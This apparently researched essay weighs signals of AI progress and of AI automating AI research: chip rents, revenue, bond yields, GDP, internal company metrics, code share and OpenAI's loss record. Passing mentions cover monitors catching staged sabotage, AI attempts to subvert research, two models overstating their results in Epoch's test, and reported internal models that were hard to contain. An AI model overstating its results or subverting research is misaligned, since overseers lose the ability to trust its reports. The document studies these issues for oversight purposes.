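- Hoarding. AI laboratories renewed contracts on old clusters, and customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up. Some sublet part of what they had.
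- Investors' money. Laboratories that have just raised capital rent chips to train models, and this demand reflects expectations in the same way as capital spending.
- Other uses of AI. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as a major source of demand early in the year, alongside agents.
- Shortages of newer chips. In September 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, and connected the rise with firms that could not get enough of Nvidia's later models.

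If a supply problem alone had raised the price, the quantity sold would have stalled. Epoch AI found some signs that growth in chip sales was slowing, but they were not statistically significant. Demand was therefore probably the main cause of the price increase, though not all of that demand came from agents.

The level of H100 rents is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction index with 36 advertisements from the same month, whose median was $3.53. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* gives a smaller rise for China than the roughly 40% SemiAnalysis measured over a similar period. An observer should follow one index rather than combine several.

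The most serious weakness of this evidence is that chips were also scarce in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out but before agents were much use. Wiblin notes that renting an H100 in mid-2026 cost only a little more than it had two years earlier. High rents show strong demand for AI, which chatbots alone have been enough to create.

### Whether the money moved first

| Date | Benchmarks | Revenue and rents |
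|---|---|---|
| April–October 2024 | progress speeds up on Epoch's index, then on METR's time horizon | combined run rate roughly triples during the year |
| October 2025 | | H100 rent reaches its low of $1.70 |
| December 2025 | METR publishes 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 | combined run rate about $30 billion |
| January–March 2026 | METR publishes about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 | rent passes $2 in late January; Anthropic's run rate more than triples in the quarter |
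| May 2026 | METR warns that its longest measurements are unreliable | Anthropic's run rate reaches $47 billion |
| July–September 2026 | METR's public suite is still waiting for harder tasks | Anthropic's growth slows to 47% |

Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its combined benchmark index to April 2024, and the one in METR's data to October 2024. Revenue did not accelerate beyond its earlier pace until 2025, and its largest jump came in 2026, more than a year after the benchmarks sped up. The gap was far shorter for the agents of late 2025. METR's score for Opus 4.5 appeared in December, and the rent and revenue figures became striking one to three months later, between late January and March.

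The rent had stopped falling slightly earlier, in October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis attributes the change to open models and growing everyday use, so it is hard to count it as an early sign of the new agents. The public also could not have used this index then, because SemiAnalysis showed it only to clients until the spring.

The order is similar for newer chips. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that each major model release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a jump in the rent of Nvidia's B200, which rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of spring 2026. This may be coincidence, because companies release major models so often that almost any jump would fall close to one. If the releases did raise the rent, the increases still followed the benchmark scores, which companies usually publish on the day of release.

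Revenue was most useful as a signal when the benchmark had failed. In the spring of 2026, METR could say little about models with time horizons beyond 16 hours, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter, which was good evidence that its models were still becoming more useful. In the third quarter, relying on revenue would have misled a forecaster, because revenue growth fell sharply while models kept improving at long tasks.

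### Interest rates

Share prices and rents concern particular companies and chips. If investors expected AI to transform the whole economy, the expectation should also appear in the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. They defined transformative AI as AI that either raises economic growth to 30% or more a year or kills everyone. The argument has four steps:

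1. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either.
2. If many people save less, or borrow to spend now, lenders can demand a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.
3. Bond markets are large and competitive, so long-term rates should reflect these expectations well before the AI arrives.
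4. Long-term real rates were low in January 2023. So markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

The standard formula behind the first two steps is

r = ρ + δ + θ·g

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would make it 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with ordinary growth, would make it 8%.

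These rates assume that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% in ten years. At an interest rate of 3%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $40.66 today. If the jump were certain, the bond would be worth 15 cents, because its owners would be so rich by then that another $100 would matter little to them. Weighting the two cases gives $32.56, which corresponds to a rate of 3.74%. A 20% chance of extinction in the same period has almost the same effect, because the bond would be worth nothing if everyone were dead. In both cases, a belief that would alarm most people raises the 30-year rate by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

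Other causes move long-term real yields more than expectations about AI do. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose by about two points during 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Government borrowing and the number of people saving for retirement also affect yields. The AI signal is therefore small relative to the noise, but it has almost no reporting delay because prices update throughout the trading day.

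Chow and colleagues supported the formula with evidence that long-term real rates tend to be higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth. The objections concern the other steps:

- Some people would save more. Workers who expect agents to take their jobs might want to own as many shares as possible beforehand. If this group holds enough wealth, rates could fall.
- Money might be worth more afterwards. If AI made it possible to buy something very valuable that nobody can buy today, such as decades of extra life, a rich person would still want savings.
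- Traders might be wrong and stay wrong. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect. Chow and colleagues replied that such a trader only needs other investors to change their minds, since the price moves then, and could in any case borrow and enjoy the money early.

The first objection seems the strongest, because it requires no strange assumptions about the future and people already talk about AI in this way.

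The record since publication is mixed. The 30-year real yield rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.6% at the end of 2025. If the whole rise came from AI, the same arithmetic would imply an added 28% chance of transformation during the bond's life. Few economists would attribute all of the rise to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, thought interest rates would probably have been lower without the AI boom. His point concerned heavy investment, though, rather than households expecting to be rich.

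A more direct test, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), points the other way. The paper measured US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard formula, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. They may have expected more from the models or been reassured by them. With so few releases, other news in the same weeks could also have affected yields.

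Company valuations also suggest that investors expect a great deal from AI, but not a transformation. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, which means growing about 50–60% a year from the third quarter's pace. You and Bye calculate, though not as a forecast, that an industry whose revenue kept tripling every year would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, and an investor who expected that would consider $965 billion very cheap.

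### Nordhaus's tests

Economy-wide data are the slowest to show change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether they already showed growth heading towards unlimited acceleration. This can happen if information technology is a good substitute for labour, which in the weak-link formula means an elasticity of substitution above 1. Human steps then don't hold output back, and machines do a growing share of the work as their numbers increase.

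Nordhaus derived seven tests of whether an economy is approaching a singularity. Signs include accelerating productivity growth, capital growing faster than output, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in capital. Only two of the seven tests were positive. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but slowly. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

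The income test is inherently slow. In the weak-link formula, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income grows at ρ times the growth rate of machines per worker, where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose the elasticity σ is 1.25, so ρ is 0.2, and machines currently earn 40% of income. If machines per worker grow by 10% a year, machines' share of income takes about 94 years to reach 80%. At 40% a year, it takes about 27 years. The test result could therefore stay close to negative for a decade after the economy had started down that path.

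Official statistics have since moved a little in the direction of the tests. Initial estimates for the third quarter of 2025 put the share of American business income that goes to workers at 53.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947, and growth in output per hour at a yearly rate of 4.9%, more than twice its long-run average. However, quarterly figures swing widely, and the labour share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI agents.

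### GDP and productivity

Spending on AI raises GDP even if the chips sit idle, so GDP growth alone doesn't show that AI is doing useful work. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He added that without the boom, cheaper credit and electricity might have made up about half of the lost growth.

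Later estimates were smaller. Fortune (2026) quoted analysts who thought that AI investment and extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen probably explained a third of growth in late 2025. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens estimated that AI capital spending plausibly contributed about 0.4%, which he thought was much smaller than the equivalent in the late 1990s.

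*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock-market boom. Furman considers the construction boom one of the largest in American peacetime history, but most of the money pays for imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $70 billion on foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $70 billion, and GDP rises by $30 billion. The 92% figure from 2025 did not subtract imports.

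None of these figures measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman calls the evidence on that "debatable and not large". Productivity statistics can't yet show whether the investment will turn out to be a bubble or a productivity boom like that of the 1990s, a question discussed in a March article from the IMF (2026).

It will take many years of productivity data to confirm or rule out a small effect from agents, even without the J-curve. Suppose noise typically moves yearly productivity growth by about one percentage point, and agents add half a point. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but the half-point gain would take 16 years to reach two standard deviations of the averaged noise. If agents added two points a year, one year would be enough.

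## Records held inside AI companies

Economy-wide productivity figures could take 16 years to reveal a small effect from agents, but an AI company's own records should change much sooner. Its staff get each model before the public does and use it heavily for programming, a task that suits agents well. They also control the chips and don't have to convince a client or a regulator. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, shows how much code each engineer contributes, with separate marks for when staff got Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released.

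The response delay is therefore close to zero, but outsiders have to wait for the company to publish. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up from October 2025, and the public learned of it 13 months later. METR's score for Claude Opus 4.5 came out in December 2025, so the public had a sign from a benchmark 11 months before it learned of the speedup.

### Fourteen things a company could measure

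In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for how far AI is taking over AI research and what follows from that. Grouped by what they reveal, the metrics are:

| What they reveal | Metrics |
|---|---|
| What agents could do | scores on AI research tasks; trials comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
| How fast AI improves | the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score |
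| How much research AI already does | staff reports of use and gains; researchers' time; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; staff numbers and performance; division of computing; capital's share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| Whether human oversight keeps up | staged sabotage, to see if monitors catch it; tests for misbehaviour such as cheating; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

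The first two groups are mostly benchmarks, with the usual weaknesses. The third comes closest to a direct record of autonomous capability, and five of its metrics are especially informative.

**Researchers' time.** Software would sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and checking their output. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from doing research to directing AI as strong evidence of automation. A researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 2 checking agents' work, and now spends 4 and 18, is delegating but still supervising closely. If the checking hours then fell without a drop in finished work, that would be a better sign of autonomy, because the agents would need less supervision. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff might object to being watched.

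**Staff numbers.** A company that needed fewer researchers would eventually employ fewer, but probably late in the automation of research. Chan and colleagues note that people's work may become more valuable until the last step that needs a person is automated, so a company could keep hiring while AI took over most of the research. Differences in performance between researchers might change earlier, if some got far more out of agents than others.

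**Division of computing.** Comparing the computing that a company's own agents use with the computing that serves its customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. If the agents' computing rises from 10 units to 30 while the customers' rises from 40 to 80, the company has grown, but the ratio has also risen from 25% to 37.5%. The ratio can also move because customers' demand changes.

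**Capital's share of research spending.** This is

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, computing makes up 75% of its spending. That share rises to 86% if agents let the company halve its other costs, but it also rises to 83% if the company just spends $4 billion more on a bigger training run. Accountants could calculate the share from existing records, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the computing was divided among uses.

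**High-stakes decisions.** Managers would fill in a short survey whenever they approve a large training run, divide computing between teams or release a model. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Of the five records, this one is the hardest to explain by anything other than trust in AI. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

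Chan and colleagues admit that many of their metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened. Small increases in a metric near full automation could also mean large increases in research speed. If AI does a fraction *f* of the original work in negligible time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Raising *f* from 95% to 97.5% would therefore double the speed, from 20 to 40 times the original.

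### The share of code that AI writes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that reach production, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given also includes scripts and experimental code. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google, citing an earnings call about the end of 2025. The companies may count differently, so the gap between their figures means little.

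Claude's share of the code can be the same whether or not it has sped up the work. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but there is five times as much code.

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding would speed up research by less, because researchers do other things too. If writing code took 30% of a researcher's week and agents did 80% of that work, the researcher would save 24% of the week and could do about 32% more work.

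Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold figure implies more than this. METR's *Notes* summarise his argument that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The size of the gain depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other research inputs. If research output grew with the cube root of code, eight times the code would double output. In the earlier weak-link example, with an elasticity of 0.25, the same increase in code would raise output by only 26%.

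Cotra's preferred measure, the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, avoids some of these problems. The share of changes that AI mostly wrote is already near its ceiling, so it can't show much further progress. If AI mostly writes 85% of changes and is the main reviewer for a tenth of those, Cotra's measure would be 8.5%, and it could rise tenfold while the share AI mostly wrote stayed the same.

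Anthropic hasn't published this figure. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Anthropic also describes human review as a new bottleneck, so people evidently still check a lot of the code. One weakness of Cotra's measure is that it counts an engineer who approves changes without reading them as a human reviewer.

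### What a fourfold gain should imply

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the actual figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

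Outsiders can check such a claim by asking how much faster the models should then improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this calculation, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, helped with the modelling. Models improve through more computing and through better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. To find better algorithms they need computing for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and computing grows as before, the calculation is roughly

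speed of progress = 1 + s × (√L − 1)

where *L* is the gain in researchers' labour and *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. Cotra's assumptions put *s* at between a half and two-thirds. A true fourfold gain in labour should then make progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes a gain of about six to nine times.

Cotra thinks the gain now has to be even larger, perhaps tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times with internal models. If a company claims a gain like that but its models improve no faster than before, either the claim is wrong or something else is holding research back.

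Anthropic's models seem to be improving faster. METR investigated this for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times.

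The evidence that METR could publish was itself an index of benchmark scores, which Anthropic adapted from one of Epoch AI's. The reasons for crediting AI with the speedup were redacted, which leaves room for another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before agents could help much. Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), arriving a year later. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace up since, and the public can't settle that without the redacted evidence.

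A doubling also does not mean that AI progress now feeds itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) calculates that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing. Its rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, and rising. Over ten points, productivity would grow to 4.0 times its starting level at 15% per point, but only 2.4 times at 9%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments already stops extra labour from helping, but does not rule out that it will later.

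### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record that companies usually keep to themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each small piece of text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece that really comes next, and

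loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that typically gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise that to 51%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 58%. The public saw the change nine months after it began.

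The record is striking, but several things weaken it as a sign that AI is doing the research:

- It may show OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by very roughly 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is about three times the long-run average.
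- It leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Somebody who watched only the loss would have missed the years in which agents became useful.
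- The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the company has changed how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it.

Broader capability indices don't show the same break. METR hypothesized in a December 5 note that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

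### When agents had to invent a method

Epoch AI tested more directly whether agents can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and had prior exposure to the human method.

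This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding a month later that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. It also seems to contradict an April experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

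The most likely explanation is that agents are much better at pursuing a goal than at deciding what to try. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a training script, which is another fixed goal. Claude's speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

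Anthropic also tested judgement by asking Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

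Both findings can therefore be right. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents that do this work quickly could double a company's pace without inventing anything as good as Epoch's target. Part of the gap may also come from the models, since Epoch tested two that were available to customers, while Anthropic's staff had stronger ones.

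### Who should see the figures

Disclosure matters because of those stronger models. Axios reported on November 24 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, public benchmarks would no longer cover the most capable models, and company records would be almost the only evidence left.

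Companies keep these records secret partly to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss data would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Companies may also be reluctant to publish first. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own. Embarrassment is another motive, since a figure for AI's attempts to sabotage research would worry customers.

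There are three main proposals for getting the figures out:

1. Regular public reporting. Companies would publish their best internal scores on the fixed calendar that Cotra wants, for example every three months. Cunningham and colleagues list what else they could feasibly share: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produced.
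2. Pooled figures. Companies would report to a third party, which would publish an average for the industry. Mogensen and Stockton report Cotra's objection that there are so few companies that people could guess who was who. The companies themselves could do better than guess. If three of them averaged 60% on some measure, the one at 80% would know that the other two averaged 50%.
3. Confidential reports to government, much as banks report to a central bank. Chan and colleagues suggest this for the division of computing, capital's share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts at subversion. Cotra sees the appeal but is sceptical. The right indicators are still changing, so interpreting them takes an open scientific debate, and a small agency without enough technical staff would be slow to understand them and might not be believed. Cotra compares it to a pandemic in which only governments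 had the case numbers.

Cotra's objection to confidential reporting seems right for early warning, which depends on many people checking the evidence. It is weaker for details such as exactly how a company divides its computing, which would help competitors more than the public. A company could publish these details as changes from a base quarter and give the raw numbers to an auditor. Auditing would matter under any of the three schemes. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear that the government would step in.

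Under a fourth arrangement, METR's researchers saw private data at Anthropic and published their conclusions. Anthropic could redact the evidence but could not hide that it had done so. The public got a trustworthy warning but could not check the evidence behind it.

Anthropic has also written down in advance what should count as an alarm, as Grace recommended. Its policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock-market filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had read only METR's public report, thought Anthropic already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed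 the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed.
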